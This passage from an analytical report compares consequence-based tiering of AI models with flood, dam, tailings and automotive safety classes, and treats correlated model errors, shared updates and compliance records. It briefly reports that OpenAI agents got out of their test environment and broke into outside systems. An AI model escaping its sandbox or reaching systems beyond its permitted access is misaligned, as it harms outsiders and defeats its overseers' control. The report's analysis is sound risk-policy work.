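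A second difficulty is the effort of tracing failures to harm. A developer may have millions of business customers, and few of them can do this as carefully as a health service can. Most would probably rely on the developer's own description of the model, so the question of what the developer can say about it remains.

### Using scenario models to rank

Other researchers accept that the risk estimates are poor but think they may still rank safeguards correctly. Jackson and colleagues argue that two risk models can give very different estimates of yearly damage and still both show that one safeguard helps more than another, and that this agreement is a good sign. They compare this with weather forecasting, where combining several imperfect models gives better-calibrated predictions. Touzet and colleagues go further and propose that developers build scenario models, independent experts audit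 them, and regulators compare the results with a limit on tolerable risk.

If all the estimates are too high by the same factor, their ranking does not change. A reviewer can also inspect a scenario model and dispute a specific number in it, which is hard to do with a general judgement that an AI model seems dangerous.

But there is little evidence so far that the rankings agree. Murray and colleagues could compare human and simulated experts on only one of their nine scenarios, so nobody knows whether the two groups would have ranked all nine the same way. The simulated experts also sometimes estimated less added risk when the AI could solve harder problems, which should be impossible because that AI could solve all the easier ones too.

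A scenario model may also add less to the ranking of AI models than it seems to. If a better benchmark score always means more risk, and one AI model beats another on every relevant benchmark, the first will rank higher for risk under the same release conditions, whatever numbers the experts give. The scenario model is more useful when release conditions differ. Suppose one AI model would cause $60 billion of harm a year with public access, but its developer limits it to vetted users, which cuts exposure to 1%. A weaker model would cause $10 billion a year and is open to everybody. The expected annual harm is $0.6 billion for the stronger model and $10 billion for the weaker one, so the order reverses. That result depends on the 1% figure, and the published estimates of such effects are their authors' own assumptions.

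### Putting the duties on developers, or being cautious by default

If deployments and models are both hard to grade, lawmakers could regulate the company instead. Dean Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan argued for this in a 2025 paper for the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank. They would apply the duties to the few companies that spend very large amounts on developing AI, and have regulators examine how each company manages risk across all its work, including research and internal use. They argue that rules based on a model's technical features soon go out of date, and that rules based on use burden many ordinary businesses.

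The break-in fits this argument well because it came from OpenAI's internal work, involved more than one model and happened before the main model had any customers. A duty on OpenAI to run its tests safely would have applied without anyone having to assign each model to a tier. But a company's size and spending don't measure how careful it is. The approach also doesn't set a standard for how good a model has to be, so a regulator would still need some idea of the consequences of failure to judge whether the company's precautions were sufficient.

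A cautious default is another way to act without a measurement. Toh and Jain would assess a system's capability, autonomy, area of use and declared purpose, and assign the highest tier that any of these indicates. A developer could not lower the tier that a system's capability requires by calling the product educational. The system may go one tier higher until the developer shows that the safeguards work.

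The case for this rests on unequal costs. Suppose that putting a dangerous model in the lower tier would cost 100 times as much as putting a harmless one in the higher tier. With p as the probability that the model is dangerous, the higher tier is the better choice when:

p × 100 > (1 − p) × 1

This holds whenever p is above about 1%, so a regulator would not need to know the probability precisely. Developers already reason this way about biological risks. OpenAI treated GPT-5 as having reached its High threshold without definitive evidence that it had, and Anthropic provisionally applied its own threshold to Claude Opus 4.

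The weakness of a cautious default is that it needs some way to move a model to a lower tier. If nobody can show that the consequences of a model's failure are limited, every capable model will stay in the top tier, and the tier will no longer distinguish between them. The factor of 100 is also a rough estimate of consequences. A cautious default reduces how much regulators need to know, but they still need some knowledge of consequences to use it sensibly.

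### Whether breach maps are any better

Supporters of scenario models can fairly reply that flood maps are models too. Most defences have never breached, so most maps of what a breach would do have never been tested against a real one, yet governments use them to set legal standards. On this view, it would be odd to demand stronger evidence from scenario models for AI.

The reply is partly right. JBA Trust compared predicted breaches with records and found that the predictions were about ten times too high. A wrong assumption almost quadrupled the mortality estimate for part of the Betuwe. These errors are close in size to the disagreement between human and simulated experts on ransomware.

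JBA Trust's comparison concerned how often banks fail, but the consequences of a breach are better understood. Engineers can test their simulations against real disasters. The Malpasset dam in southern France collapsed in 1959 and killed more than 400 people. The police recorded how high the water had reached, and the times when electricity transformers failed showed how fast it had travelled. Modern simulations reproduce these records reasonably well, although the modellers know the answers in advance. Dutch researchers found that about 1% of the people exposed to the 2005 New Orleans flood died, a rate similar to that in earlier floods elsewhere.

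The volume of water in a reservoir also limits the harm its failure can cause. A release of 25,000 cubic metres can cover at most five hectares to an average depth of half a metre. An engineer may misjudge which five hectares would flood, but will not be wrong about the area by a factor of a hundred. No similar quantity limits the harm from a general-purpose model. An extra user, copy or task costs very little, and causing harm does not use up a fixed supply, as a flood uses up the reservoir's water.

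Jackson and colleagues use flood risk as their example of a field where experts can check their models against records. They say that AI lacks this means of validation because the catastrophes in question have not happened. Checking a model gives engineers a chance to find its errors, though it does not guarantee accuracy. Without such a check, someone who overestimated AI-assisted ransomware tenfold in 2025 might never discover the mistake.

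The reply does work against people who would reject any unvalidated estimate, because a coarse class can tolerate a large error, as the American dam classes do. AI assessors could likewise ask whether public access to a model would probably do more than a set amount of harm. They would then need enough evidence to answer yes or no, rather than a reliable estimate of the total harm.

### Ranking, bounding and measuring

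Measuring the consequences of failure means estimating their size with an error that someone can state and check. Bounding them means showing that they are at least, or at most, a certain size. Ranking them means saying which model's consequences are larger without saying how large they are. Arguments about whether AI risk can be quantified often treat these as the same, although the evidence for each differs a great deal.

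Nobody has yet measured the consequences of failure for a general-purpose model. The usage studies measure exposure, the scenario models depend on estimates that can differ more than tenfold, and the incident records cover an unknown fraction of the harm. No credible figure exists for biological weapons or loss of control. Some harms could be measured. For example, a developer could study whether people who discuss suicide with a chatbot do better or worse than similar people who don't, which would turn an exposure figure into an estimate of harm for one important use.

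For misuse that requires skill, capability tests can rank models whose abilities differ widely, such as one that completes two steps of a 32-step attack and one that completes them all. They can't reliably rank models with similar abilities. No method convincingly ranks different kinds of harm, such as those from a model that is very good at hacking and those from one that millions of lonely teenagers rely on.

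Ranking models can sometimes also give a rough upper bound on harm. If a model has been available to everyone for two years without detectable serious harm, a new model that does worse on every relevant test will probably not add much harm. The argument is weaker if people now connect models to more powerful tools, or if the kind of harm in question goes undetected.

Lower bounds on harm are the best supported. One can argue with some confidence that public access to a model capable of breaking into company networks would add more than $1 billion a year to the cost of cybercrime. Upper bounds are much harder to estimate because they have to include scenarios that nobody has worked out. Jackson and colleagues point out that this is a problem for setting thresholds and for showing that a system is safe, because both require upper bounds or worst cases.

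A lower bound on harm can justify moving a model into a stricter class, because anything left out of the estimate could only have made it too low. Moving a model into a more lenient class requires an upper bound, which shows that the harm stays below some level. At present, this is mostly possible for a single deployment where other software enforces limits, such as the cap on refunds, and the upper bound is only as reliable as those limits. Before OpenAI's agents got out of their test environment, the harm to outsiders looked close to zero, because the environment was supposed to keep the agents away from other people's computers.

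## Assigning and revising tiers when many uses share one model

A correct consequence class can become wrong within a few years, even if the asset has not changed. Dam engineers call the usual cause "hazard creep" and have argued for decades about who should pay for it.

### How a low-hazard dam becomes a high-hazard one

*The hazard classification of a dam can change over time (hazard creep)* defines hazard creep as a gradual rise in the expected consequences of failure, caused by development downstream of a dam or around its reservoir. New houses in the path of a breach can move a dam from the low-hazard class to the high-hazard class. Its spillway, the channel that carries floodwater safely past the dam, then usually has to pass the probable maximum flood instead of the much smaller 1-in-100-year flood.

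The engineering firm AECOM works through an invented case in a technical note that Colorado keeps in its dam safety library, *Western Dam Engineering Newsletter, Volume 4, Issue 2* (2016). Some farmers build a small irrigation dam, and houses later fill the valley below it. The required spillway flow rises from 1,000 to 10,000 cubic feet per second. AECOM assumes a simple spillway, for which:

flow = 3.0 × crest length × (depth of water over the crest)^1.5

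With water five feet deep over the crest, each foot of its length carries about 34 cubic feet per second, so the crest has to be nearly 300 feet long instead of about 30. The farmers probably couldn't afford this, and might have to store less water or remove the dam. AECOM adds that a dam can itself attract houses to the land below, because it holds back ordinary floods.

*Roadmap to Reducing Dam Safety Risks*, by the association of state dam regulators (ASDSO), reports that the United States had about 16,745 high-hazard dams in 2025 and that about 15% of them were in poor or unsatisfactory condition. FEMA counted 14,726 high-hazard dams for 2013. ASDSO attributes the growth to building downstream, not to new high-hazard dams.

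Dam regulators can reclassify a dam but generally have no say over where people build, and some of the officials who approve new houses don't know there is a dam upstream. If new houses mean the dam must be upgraded, its owner usually pays. Iowa Administrative Code's *Assignment of hazard potential* (2025) requires the state to consider expected changes in land use when it first classifies a dam and to review the classification when land use changes, but leaves the owner with all future upgrade costs. An owner can fairly object that somebody else created the danger by building there, though the neighbours can reply that the owner is keeping a lake above their homes. Some engineers suggest making housing developers share the cost, or having dam owners buy the right to keep the land below empty.

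### When people put a model to graver uses

The consequences of an AI model's mistakes can also grow after release. Customers may start by drafting emails with it and later have it sort patients' messages. The model has not changed, but its mistakes can now kill someone. This can happen much faster than hazard creep, because a housing estate takes years to build, while a customer can put a model to a new use in an afternoon by rewriting its instructions. Good performance also encourages more serious uses, much as a dam's flood protection encourages building.

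The deployer, the organisation that puts the model to use, is best placed to notice when a use's tier needs revising. If the model runs on the developer's own servers, the developer can see patterns across its customers, but it rarely sees what people do with the answers. A regulator normally sees neither of these things unless somebody reports them.

Article 25 of the EU's AI Act deals with part of this problem. A company that changes a system's intended purpose so that it becomes high-risk takes over the provider's duties, much as if the builder of the new houses had to pay for the larger spillway. The rule explicitly covers general-purpose systems. Once the duties begin in December 2027, an employer that set an ordinary chatbot to rank job applicants would itself have to manage the risks, keep the technical documents and declare the system's accuracy.

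The original provider must cooperate with the new one and supply the necessary information, unless it has clearly specified that nobody may turn its system into a high-risk one. That exception could leave the employer without enough information to carry out its duties as the new provider. A separate rule reduces the problem somewhat by requiring developers of general-purpose models to document the models' abilities and limits for companies that build on them.

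Article 25 works best when someone deliberately changes a system's purpose. If doctors gradually began recording treatment decisions with a tool meant for staff meetings, it would be hard to say who had changed its purpose, or when.

### Grading parts before anyone knows their use

The road vehicle standard ISO 26262 lets suppliers develop a part for an assumed use, and calls such a part a "safety element out of context". According to the *Best Practice Guideline* from ZVEI, a German electronics industry association, the supplier lists its assumptions in a safety manual, and the part's integrity level is valid only where its real surroundings match those assumptions.

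One of ZVEI's examples is software that locks the steering column when a car is parked. If it received a speed of zero while the car was moving, it could lock the steering, so it needs a speed signal of the highest integrity level. A supplier selling the software without knowing which cars will use it would have to state this as an assumption of use. Microchip's *Abbreviations and Definitions*, part of the chip maker's safety documentation, requires whoever builds the chip into a larger system to verify and fulfil all such assumptions. This check is needed because, as Šljivo, Gallina and colleagues explain in *Using Safety Contracts to Guide the Integration of Reusable Safety Elements*, something that affects safety in one system may not affect it in another.

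The first Ariane 5 rocket broke up about 40 seconds after launch in 1996 because its navigation software failed. Engineers had reused the software from Ariane 4 without checking that it could handle the new rocket's higher horizontal speed. The calculation that failed served no purpose on Ariane 5 after lift-off. The backup computer ran the same software and had already shut down for the same reason.

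An AI developer following the automotive method might state that its model misses fewer than 1% of urgent patient messages, provided the messages are in English and a nurse reads the routine queue the same day. The health service would check both conditions and run its own tests if either did not hold. A developer could make such claims for a few important uses but not for every use of a general-purpose model, so most deployers would get no safety claim.

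US federal agencies take a more cautious approach to their information systems. Under NIST's *Standards for Security Categorization of Federal Information and Information Systems* (2004), they rate how much harm would follow from a loss of confidentiality, integrity or availability. *Selecting security control baselines*, which reproduces later federal guidance, calls the rule for combining the ratings the "high water mark", because the system takes the highest rating of any information it holds. With invented ratings, the health service's system would come out like this:

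| Information | Confidentiality | Integrity | Availability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff meeting notes | Low | Low | Low |
| Patient messages | Moderate | High | High |
| Whole system | Moderate | High | High |

This rule makes sense for break-ins, since an intruder who reaches the meeting notes may reach the patient messages too. An agency can avoid the higher rating for the notes by moving them to a separate system. A developer who applied the rule to a model would have to meet the requirements of the highest-stakes use it allowed, or offer a separate service for high-stakes uses and keep them off the ordinary one. Deployers would have to declare their uses. The rule suits model theft and faulty updates, which can affect every user. It suits ordinary errors less well, since a wrong date in the meeting notes does not endanger a patient just because the same model sorts the messages.

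Mining companies face a problem similar to hazard creep, because they store wet waste, called tailings, behind dams that may grow for decades while towns grow around them. The *Global Industry Standard on Tailings Management* (2020) requires a company planning a new dam to draw up preliminary designs for its current consequence class and for higher ones, up to "Extreme". The company can then build for the Extreme class immediately, or build for the current class and show that an upgrade to Extreme will remain feasible throughout the dam's life. If it builds for the current class, it must review that class at least every five years, and sooner if the surroundings change materially. It has three years to complete any upgrade the review requires.

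An AI developer would do the equivalent by releasing a model with safeguards strict enough for the gravest class, or by keeping the ability to add them. A developer that runs the model on its own servers can add filters, restrict customers or withdraw the model. The deployer would review its own use and keep a fallback ready, such as enough trained nurses to read every message. The five-year interval would be far too long for models that developers replace every few months.

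| Approach | Developer's part | Deployer's part | Who mainly pays if the use becomes graver |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated assumptions of use | Test the model for certain uses and publish the conditions | Check every condition and test anything outside them | Deployer |
| Rating by highest impact | Meet the requirements for the gravest use it allows | Declare uses and keep grave ones separate | All customers, through the price |
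| Design for a higher class | Build for the gravest class or keep the upgrade possible | Review the use and keep a fallback ready | Developer, partly in advance |
| EU rule on changed purpose | Supply information, unless it has ruled out high-risk use | Take over the provider's duties after changing the purpose | The company that changes the purpose |

The tailings standard handles unpredictable changes best, but a company has to pay for some safety it may never need. Stating assumptions of use is cheaper and probably easier for AI developers to adopt, though it relies on deployers to notice when an assumption stops being true.

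### Fifty health services and one update

All four approaches can still miss harm that builds up across deployments. If 50 health services use the same message sorter and each stays within its limit of 0.1 serious harms a year, the expected total could reach 5 a year. That total alone is no reason to tighten the limit, because each patient is as safe as before and 50 times as many patients benefit.

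A shared fault can affect many services at once. If a faulty update hid every urgent message for a week, and the overworked nurses caught only half of them, a single service could expect about one serious harm. If all 50 services received the update, it would hide about 1,900 urgent messages and the nurses would miss about 960 of them, leading to about 48 serious harms on average. Each service's assessment would include only the one harm expected at that service.

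Suppose a regulator would tolerate such a week once in ten years at one service. If it required an event with 50 times the harm to be 50 times less likely, it would tolerate the shared failure once in 500 years. Under the stricter Dutch rule for chemical plants, which squares the factor, the limit would be once in 25,000 years. No test of an update could show that failures are that rare, so it is more practical to limit how many services an update reaches at once. If the developer first sent each update to one service for a week, and somebody there noticed the missing messages, the expected harm would be about one instead of 48.

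In July 2024, a faulty update that the security company CrowdStrike had not released in stages crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, including many in hospitals. Some customers had chosen to run older versions of its software to avoid such problems, but that setting did not apply to this kind of update. CrowdStrike then promised to release such updates in stages. Customers can't easily arrange staged releases themselves, because if all 50 health services wait for another to go first, nobody finds the fault.

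Services that share a model could also test it faster by pooling their messages. Fifty services together receive 100,000 urgent messages a year, so they would take about 11 days to collect the 3,000 needed to test for a 0.1% miss rate, while one service would take a year and a half. Each service would still have to check that the pooled messages resembled its own.

### Whether different models make different mistakes

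The health services could reduce the shared risk by using different models, or by giving each service a second model as a check. The benefit depends on how often the models fail on the same messages. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give the standard formula for two models with error rates p₁ and p₂, where ρ is the correlation between their errors:

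both wrong = p₁ × p₂ + ρ × √(p₁(1 − p₁)) × √(p₂(1 − p₂))

Suppose each of two models misses 1% of urgent messages, and the service treats a message as urgent if either flags it. If their errors were independent, both would miss 1 message in 10,000. Gorbett and colleagues tested 15 models on true and false statements and found an average correlation of about 0.25 between errors in their text answers. At that correlation, both models would miss about 1 message in 390, so adding a second model would cut misses by a factor of about 4 instead of 100.

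Pairing models from different families did little to stop both from making the same mistake. When Gorbett and colleagues estimated the models' judgements from their internal activity, errors were less correlated between families (0.26) than within them (0.36). But both models accepted the same false statement 8.9% of the time when they came from different families, compared with 9.8% when they came from the same one. With another way of reading the activity, the rate was slightly higher for different families, at 8.9% compared with 8.4%. The models' accuracy mattered more, so a health service should probably choose a second model for its accuracy rather than because it comes from another company.

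Other studies also found a lot of overlap, using different measures. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) found that when two models on one leaderboard were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% for random guessing. More accurate models agreed more often when both were wrong. Two models sold by different companies, Google and Writer, agreed on 99.9% of the questions that both got wrong, although neither company had announced any connection. A customer who bought both for safety would have gained almost nothing. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that failed a question picked the same wrong option 87% of the time. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%.

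Even a complete set of pairwise correlations may not show how often all the models fail together. Suppose three models each fail two of four questions, and every pair has exactly one failure in common. If all three share the same failure, nobody can get that question right by choosing among their answers, but if each pair shares a different one, every question has at least one correct answer. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026) found that 67 models from 21 providers all failed the same 17 of 330 mathematics problems, or 5.2%, about 2.5 times the rate that their pairwise correlations predicted. Seventeen is a small number, and a mistake in the answer key would also make every model appear to fail.

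Redundancy can still be worth having. *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated a 1986 experiment in which people independently wrote versions of the same missile-defence program, but used AI agents instead of people. Of the versions the agents wrote, 48 passed an initial test. On a million random inputs, at least two of these failed together 429 times, compared with 115 expected if their failures were independent. Many versions contained the same geometrical mistake, even when they were written in different programming languages.

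Combining three versions by majority vote cut the average number of failures from 387 to 131. More than half of the original average came from one very poor version, which the other two in a group could outvote. The worst groups still failed 419 times, because at least two of their versions shared a fault. Voting therefore protects well against one bad system, but much less against a fault that most of the systems share.

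Shared models can also harm people in ways that no single deployer sees. Bommasani, Bana and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring*, studied 4 million real applications to 156 employers that used screening models from one company, pymetrics. Among people who applied for ten positions, the models recommended rejecting 4% from all ten, more than expected by chance. An employer assessing only its own system would count one lost opportunity even if the applicant had lost all ten. An applicant would need to submit 25 applications to bring the risk of being rejected from all of them below 0.1%, compared with 10 if the decisions were independent.

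Hedden and Raghavan (2026), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, warn against assuming that a shared algorithm is worse than many different ones. They doubt that sharing one makes people more likely to be rejected everywhere, and they criticise the quick comparison with a field planted with one crop. Some agreement between hiring systems is legitimate, since several employers may have good reasons to reject the same person. A faulty update is a clearer case of harm, because nobody benefits when 50 health services miss the same message.

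### One grade for the model or one for each deployment

Setting a model's tier by its highest-stakes use would make every business that deploys it meet the strictest requirements. Suppose 1,000 businesses use a model, 20 of them in settings where an error could kill someone. A full assessment costs £50,000 and a brief check £1,000. Fully assessing all 1,000 businesses would cost £50 million, while briefly checking them all and then fully assessing the 20 would cost £2 million.

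The brief check might miss some of the 20 grave uses. If it missed two, the cheaper scheme would still be better unless full assessments would have prevented more than £24 million of harm at each. A full assessment could prevent that much harm at a chemical plant, but probably not at a small clinic. The result also depends on deployers answering honestly, and a deployer can save £50,000 by describing its use as harmless.

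If a model's tier depends on the use where failure would do the most harm, a developer may be tempted to forbid such uses in its terms, claim a lower tier and avoid finding out whether customers comply. If it accepted the higher tier and raised its price, some customers might switch to a cheaper model with weaker safeguards.

The cost argument changes for precautions that a developer pays for once. Releasing updates in stages, protecting the model from theft and testing it for dangerous abilities cost about the same with 20 customers as with 1,000. If they cost £5 million in total, that is £5,000 per customer when there are 1,000. A failure in any of these precautions could affect every deployment, so it is reasonable to base the requirements for them on the gravest use that the developer allows or can foresee. Lowering miss rates and adding human checks cost money at each deployment, and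 the right level depends on what the model does there, so the deployer's own consequence class should determine the requirements for both.

Under this division, the developer would have to tell deployers how the model fails and when it is about to change. Deployers would have to report higher-stakes uses and serious failures to the developer, because no single deployer can tell whether a failure is isolated or an early case of a common one.

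### Models with published weights

That exchange of information breaks down when a developer publishes a model's weights, because anyone can then run a copy without telling the developer. The developer can count downloads, but one download may serve a student's experiment or a hospital group with a million patients. It can't rate the model by its most serious actual use, because it doesn't know what that use is.

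A developer that publishes a model's weights also can't keep an upgrade possible in the sense of the tailings standard, because it can't add safeguards to copies on other people's computers. Applied strictly, that standard would require the developer to meet the requirements of the most severe class before publishing. This may be impossible for some dangerous abilities, since users can remove a model's safety training cheaply. The same rule would be needlessly strict for a small model that only translates menus, but to justify a lower class, the developer would first need evidence that the model's abilities limit the harm it could do.

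The EU's rules exempt a developer from writing the usual documents for companies that build on its model if the model has a free and open-source licence, its weights and basic technical information are public, and it doesn't pose systemic risk. A hospital that builds a high-risk system on such a model still has the provider's duties for that system, but may have to find out for itself how the model fails.

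Published weights do protect deployers from one kind of common-mode failure. A health service that runs its own copy decides when to update it, so the developer can't change the model at all 50 services overnight. The services would still share every fault in the model they downloaded. If somebody found a serious fault, the developer could publish a corrected version but would have no list of the services that needed it.

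## What happens when assets and AI systems fall below the minimum

A health service that finds its message sorter misses too many urgent messages can't simply switch the sorter off once nurses depend on it. Flood managers have the same problem, because at any moment thousands of their assets are below the minimum grade and still have to hold back water. The Environment Agency publishes the share of assets that meet their minimum, so England's record is a good test of whether such a standard is kept when budgets are tight.

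### The English record since 2018

The published figure covers the about 65,000 assets that the agency itself maintains in high-consequence systems, which are groups of defences that together protect many properties. The shares up to 2024/25 come from *F2b*.

| Year | Share at required condition at year end | Target | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2018/19 | 97.9% | 98% | Just missed |
| 2019/20 | 96.1% | 98% | Missed |
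| 2020/21 | 94.5% | 98% | Missed |
| 2021/22 | 91.8% | 98% | Missed |
| 2022/23 | 94.5% | 98% | Missed |
| 2023/24 | 92.6% | 94.5% | Missed |
| 2024/25 | 92.8% | 94.5% | Missed |
| 2025/26 | 93.0% | 92% | Met |
| 2026/27 | – | 93.5% | – |

The share below the minimum rose from 2.1% to 7.0% (about 4,600 assets). The dip in 2021/22 may not be real, because the agency was moving to a new record system that year and told auditors that the true figure was probably about 94%.

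Official figures for 2025/26 differ slightly because they refer to different dates. The Environment Agency's (2026) quarterly scorecard gives 92.7% for the first quarter and 92.9% for the second and third. For the end of March 2026, the Environment Agency's (2026) business plan gives 93%, and the minister, Hardy (2026), gave parliament a figure of 93.0%.

The change of target matters more than these small differences. In March 2025 the Environment Agency rated its own share of 92.8% "red" because the target was 94.5%. Three months later, 92.7% was enough because the target had dropped to 92%. The lower target allowed more walls to miss their required grade, but did not lower the grade required of any particular wall.

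### What 98% would have cost

*Resilience to flooding* (2023), a report by the National Audit Office, the UK's public spending watchdog, says the agency chose 98% because it calculated that this share would give the lowest total cost in the long run, counting both maintenance and replacement. A target of 100% would be poor value because major repairs can take more than three years, so some assets will always be waiting for them, and hurrying the work costs extra.

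In 2021 the Environment Agency estimated that keeping 98% of assets at or above the minimum would cost £235 million a year. Defra asked the Treasury for £221 million, which the agency thought would be enough for 96%. The agency received £201 million for 2022/23 and agreed with Defra to aim for 94–95%. It estimated that the full £235 million would return an average of £11 for every £1 spent, mostly by reducing flood damage to homes. The missing £34 million would not necessarily have returned as much, since it makes sense to do the most valuable work first.

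By summer 2023 the share was 93.5%, and the National Audit Office reported that 203,000 properties were at increased risk as a result. Spending another £34 million would not necessarily have removed the extra risk for all of them, because even at 98% some properties would be behind an asset below its minimum. The Environment Agency's *Flood and coastal erosion risk management report* (2025) says that a later £108 million of extra maintenance money would maintain or restore the expected protection of only 14,500 properties.

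Over two years the agency underspent its budget for building new defences by £310 million, about nine times the yearly gap in maintenance funding. The Treasury separates the two budgets but allows some transfers between them. The auditors criticised Defra and the agency for never working out whether a transfer in 2022/23 would have been better value than saving the money for later construction.

Transfers came later, when the same standard cost more to meet. In the Environmental Audit Committee's *Oral evidence* (2025), the agency's chief executive, Philip Duffy, told MPs he had £72 million for maintenance in 2025/26 on top of a baseline of £215 million. The total of £287 million held the share at about 93%, although it was well above the £235 million once estimated for 98%. The two sums may not cover exactly the same work, but inflation, ageing assets and storm damage presumably explain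 most of the difference. Duffy also said that rebuilding a collapsed asset costs far more than maintaining it, and that 98% was probably out of reach with the money planned up to 2029.

### What the agency does about an asset below its minimum

Inspectors who find an asset at serious risk of failure report it at once, and the agency puts temporary protection in place before the permanent repair. If a defect is less urgent, the agency monitors the asset more closely until a crew can repair it. Some assets count as below their minimum only because inspectors have not been able to examine them fully.

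An asset below its minimum has not necessarily failed. In the earlier invented example of an embankment, decay from grade 2 to grade 4 raised the yearly chance of a breach from 1 in 260 to 1 in 63, so even at grade 4 the embankment would probably hold in any given year. But a major repair may take three years, and over that time the chance of a breach would be about 1 in 21 at grade 4, compared with 1 in 87 at grade 2.

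Defra has given an assurance that an asset below target presents no risk of failure. It made a weaker claim in *Public Accounts Committee report into flood resilience and flood defences* (2024), a reply to critical press coverage. There, officials expected 95% of the agency's 76,000 assets to work as designed in a flood, which leaves about 3,800 not covered by that claim. The agency gave the most accurate explanation when it told the auditors that an asset below its minimum is more likely not to perform as designed.

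### Assets that belong to somebody else

The published percentage leaves out most of the assets that protect large numbers of people. According to the Environment Agency, other owners maintain about 95,000 assets in high-consequence systems, compared with its own 65,000. Many of these other owners' assets connect directly to the agency's defences, so a neglected private wall can let water in behind them even when the agency maintains them well.

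The agency inspects these assets and advises their owners, but it can't always force an owner to make repairs. It can make the repairs itself only on main rivers and the coast, and only where the public benefit justifies the cost. The National Audit Office reported that a further 50,000 properties were at increased risk in summer 2023 because of other owners' assets. Local authorities maintain about 7% of these assets but receive no central government money set aside for the work.

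Sometimes nobody knows who owns an asset. Duffy told the Environmental Audit Committee about a case in East Yorkshire involving the agency, a water company and a waterways charity. The arrangements dated from the early 1980s and no records had survived. An MP suggested giving public bodies the power to find out who owns a defence. Duffy doubted that this would solve much, because the argument is usually about who will pay, and whoever starts maintaining an asset may also take on legal liability for it.

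### Whether a minimum that can be missed is still useful

A minimum grade can direct money well even if many assets miss it, because managers can see which ones to repair first. In July 2025, 92.7% of the agency's high-consequence assets met their target, compared with 91.4% of all its assets, according to Beyond the Vote (2025), a website that summarised the agency's letter to MPs. If about 65,000 of the agency's 90,000 assets are in high-consequence systems, about 88% of the rest must have met their target. The agency seems to have protected the places where failure would do the most harm.

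The standard also gave critics a specific shortfall to point to. Auditors could compare a £34 million maintenance shortfall with £310 million of unspent construction money, and the government later moved £108 million into maintenance over two years. The share then stopped falling. Ministers have also changed their headline measure of success, which used to count only properties that gained better protection, so maintaining an old wall did not improve the figure. Since April 2026 the measure has included properties where maintenance prevents the risk from rising.

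The opposing argument is that the minimum has become an aspiration. The agency missed its target for seven years and met it only after the target had dropped by six percentage points. The MP Barry Gardiner raised the decline with Duffy and stressed that the official wording "does say 'required'". The owner of a high-risk reservoir commits an offence by missing a safety deadline, but the agency faces no comparable penalty for leaving a flood wall below its minimum.

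A single percentage also does not show how far below the minimum an asset is. A wall that should be at grade 3 counts the same at grade 4 as at grade 5. In February 2026 an MP asked how many assets were at each grade, and a separate question was about the cost of keeping them all at target. Hardy answered the question about grades with the same overall percentage, 92.9%, and gave no cost in *Flood Control* (Hardy, 2026). Counting assets equally can also distort priorities, because repairing ten short banks improves the figure more than repairing one large barrier.

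MPs have asked whether a legally binding target, as in the Netherlands, would help. Duffy was unconvinced, partly because a single target would be hard to apply to harms as different as a flooded garden and a flooded living room. This is a reasonable objection to a national limit on flood risk, but a weaker one to a binding rule on the condition of assets, since the agency already grades every asset. However, inspectors' grades are often out by one, and a binding rule would give managers a reason to prefer the inspector who gives a doubtful wall a 3.

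The minimum seems to have worked fairly well for choosing between assets, but it did not determine the budget. When the minimum and the budget conflicted, the government kept the budget and lowered the target, though the shortfall it had accepted remained public.

### How many AI systems meet their requirements

The English percentage means something because the agency knows roughly how many assets it has. Governments mostly lack such a count for AI systems.

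Canada has required federal departments to publish impact assessments of automated decision systems since 2020. The Conversation's *The federal government's proposed AI legislation misses the mark on protecting Canadians* reported in 2024 that departments had published only 18 assessments. The Government of Canada's *Canada launches first register of AI uses in federal government* (2025) announced a list of more than 400 AI systems at 42 institutions.

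The compliance rate is unknown because nobody has published how many of the 400 systems need an assessment. Dividing 18 by 400 would give a rate below 5%, but that would be unfair because the counts are more than a year apart and the register includes early research and tools that make no decisions about people. The directive also originally left out systems that departments had built or bought before April 2020. Scassa, in *Canada's proposed AI Register*, notes that the assessments are supposed to be public "and some are", and suggests that the register link to them.

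The register could also easily omit a system altogether if no department had assessed it and nobody had asked about it. The Government of Canada's *Progress on AI in government* says that officials compiled the register from existing sources, including published impact assessments, information requests and answers to parliamentary questions.

US federal agencies publish yearly inventories of their AI uses. The first ones were unreliable. In December 2023 the Government Accountability Office, which audits agencies for Congress, found incomplete or inaccurate entries at 15 of the 20 agencies that had submitted one. In the 2024 inventory, which followed an earlier version of the current rules, agencies listed more than 1,700 uses and classed 227 of them, about 13%, as affecting people's rights or safety.

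Agencies must now publish summaries of the waivers that excuse high-impact uses from the minimum practices. The number of waivers alone is a poor measure of compliance, because an agency with none may have met every requirement or may have classed very few of its uses as high-impact.

The EU's duties for high-risk systems have not started, so there is no compliance record yet, but researchers have tested whether companies could tell which tier their systems were in. In 2023 appliedAI, a German organisation that helps companies adopt AI, tried to classify 106 business systems under the draft law. It judged 18% high-risk and 42% low-risk, and could not decide about the other 40%. The doubtful cases were mostly in critical infrastructure, employment, policing and product safety. Legislators have since exempted systems that pose no significant risk and clarified what a safety component is, so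 the share of doubtful cases may be different now. The exemption may have made some cases harder to decide, because a company also has to judge whether its system does only a narrow or preparatory task.

### The incentive to choose a lower tier

When the tier is unclear, an AI company usually has a reason to choose the lower one, because a higher tier brings only costs unless customers value the extra assurance. Flood managers have the opposite incentive, since a higher consequence class may bring more public money for repairs.

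Suppose a company would spend €300,000 to meet the high-risk requirements, and would be fined €2 million if a regulator caught it in the wrong tier. Choosing the lower tier is cheaper on average whenever the chance of getting caught is below 15%. A regulator can change this calculation by raising the fine, checking more companies, or making the wrong tier harder to defend.

Registration makes checking easier. A provider that uses the EU's exemption has to enter its system in a public database, so a rival or a journalist could notice that one tool for screening job applicants is registered as exempt while a similar one is registered as high-risk. If a regulator finds that a provider chose the lower tier to escape its duties, it can fine the provider. But a company that decides its system isn't on the Annex III list at all does not have to register anything.

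New York City's audits of automated hiring tools show why it matters who decides whether a rule applies. Since July 2023, employers there have had to commission a yearly independent audit of these tools for bias and post the results. But the rule covers only tools that replace human judgement or substantially assist it, and employers decide for themselves whether theirs do. Researchers from Cornell University, Consumer Reports and the institute Data & Society checked 391 employers and found audit results from 18. They could not tell whether the others were breaking the law, had no such tool or had decided that theirs was not covered.

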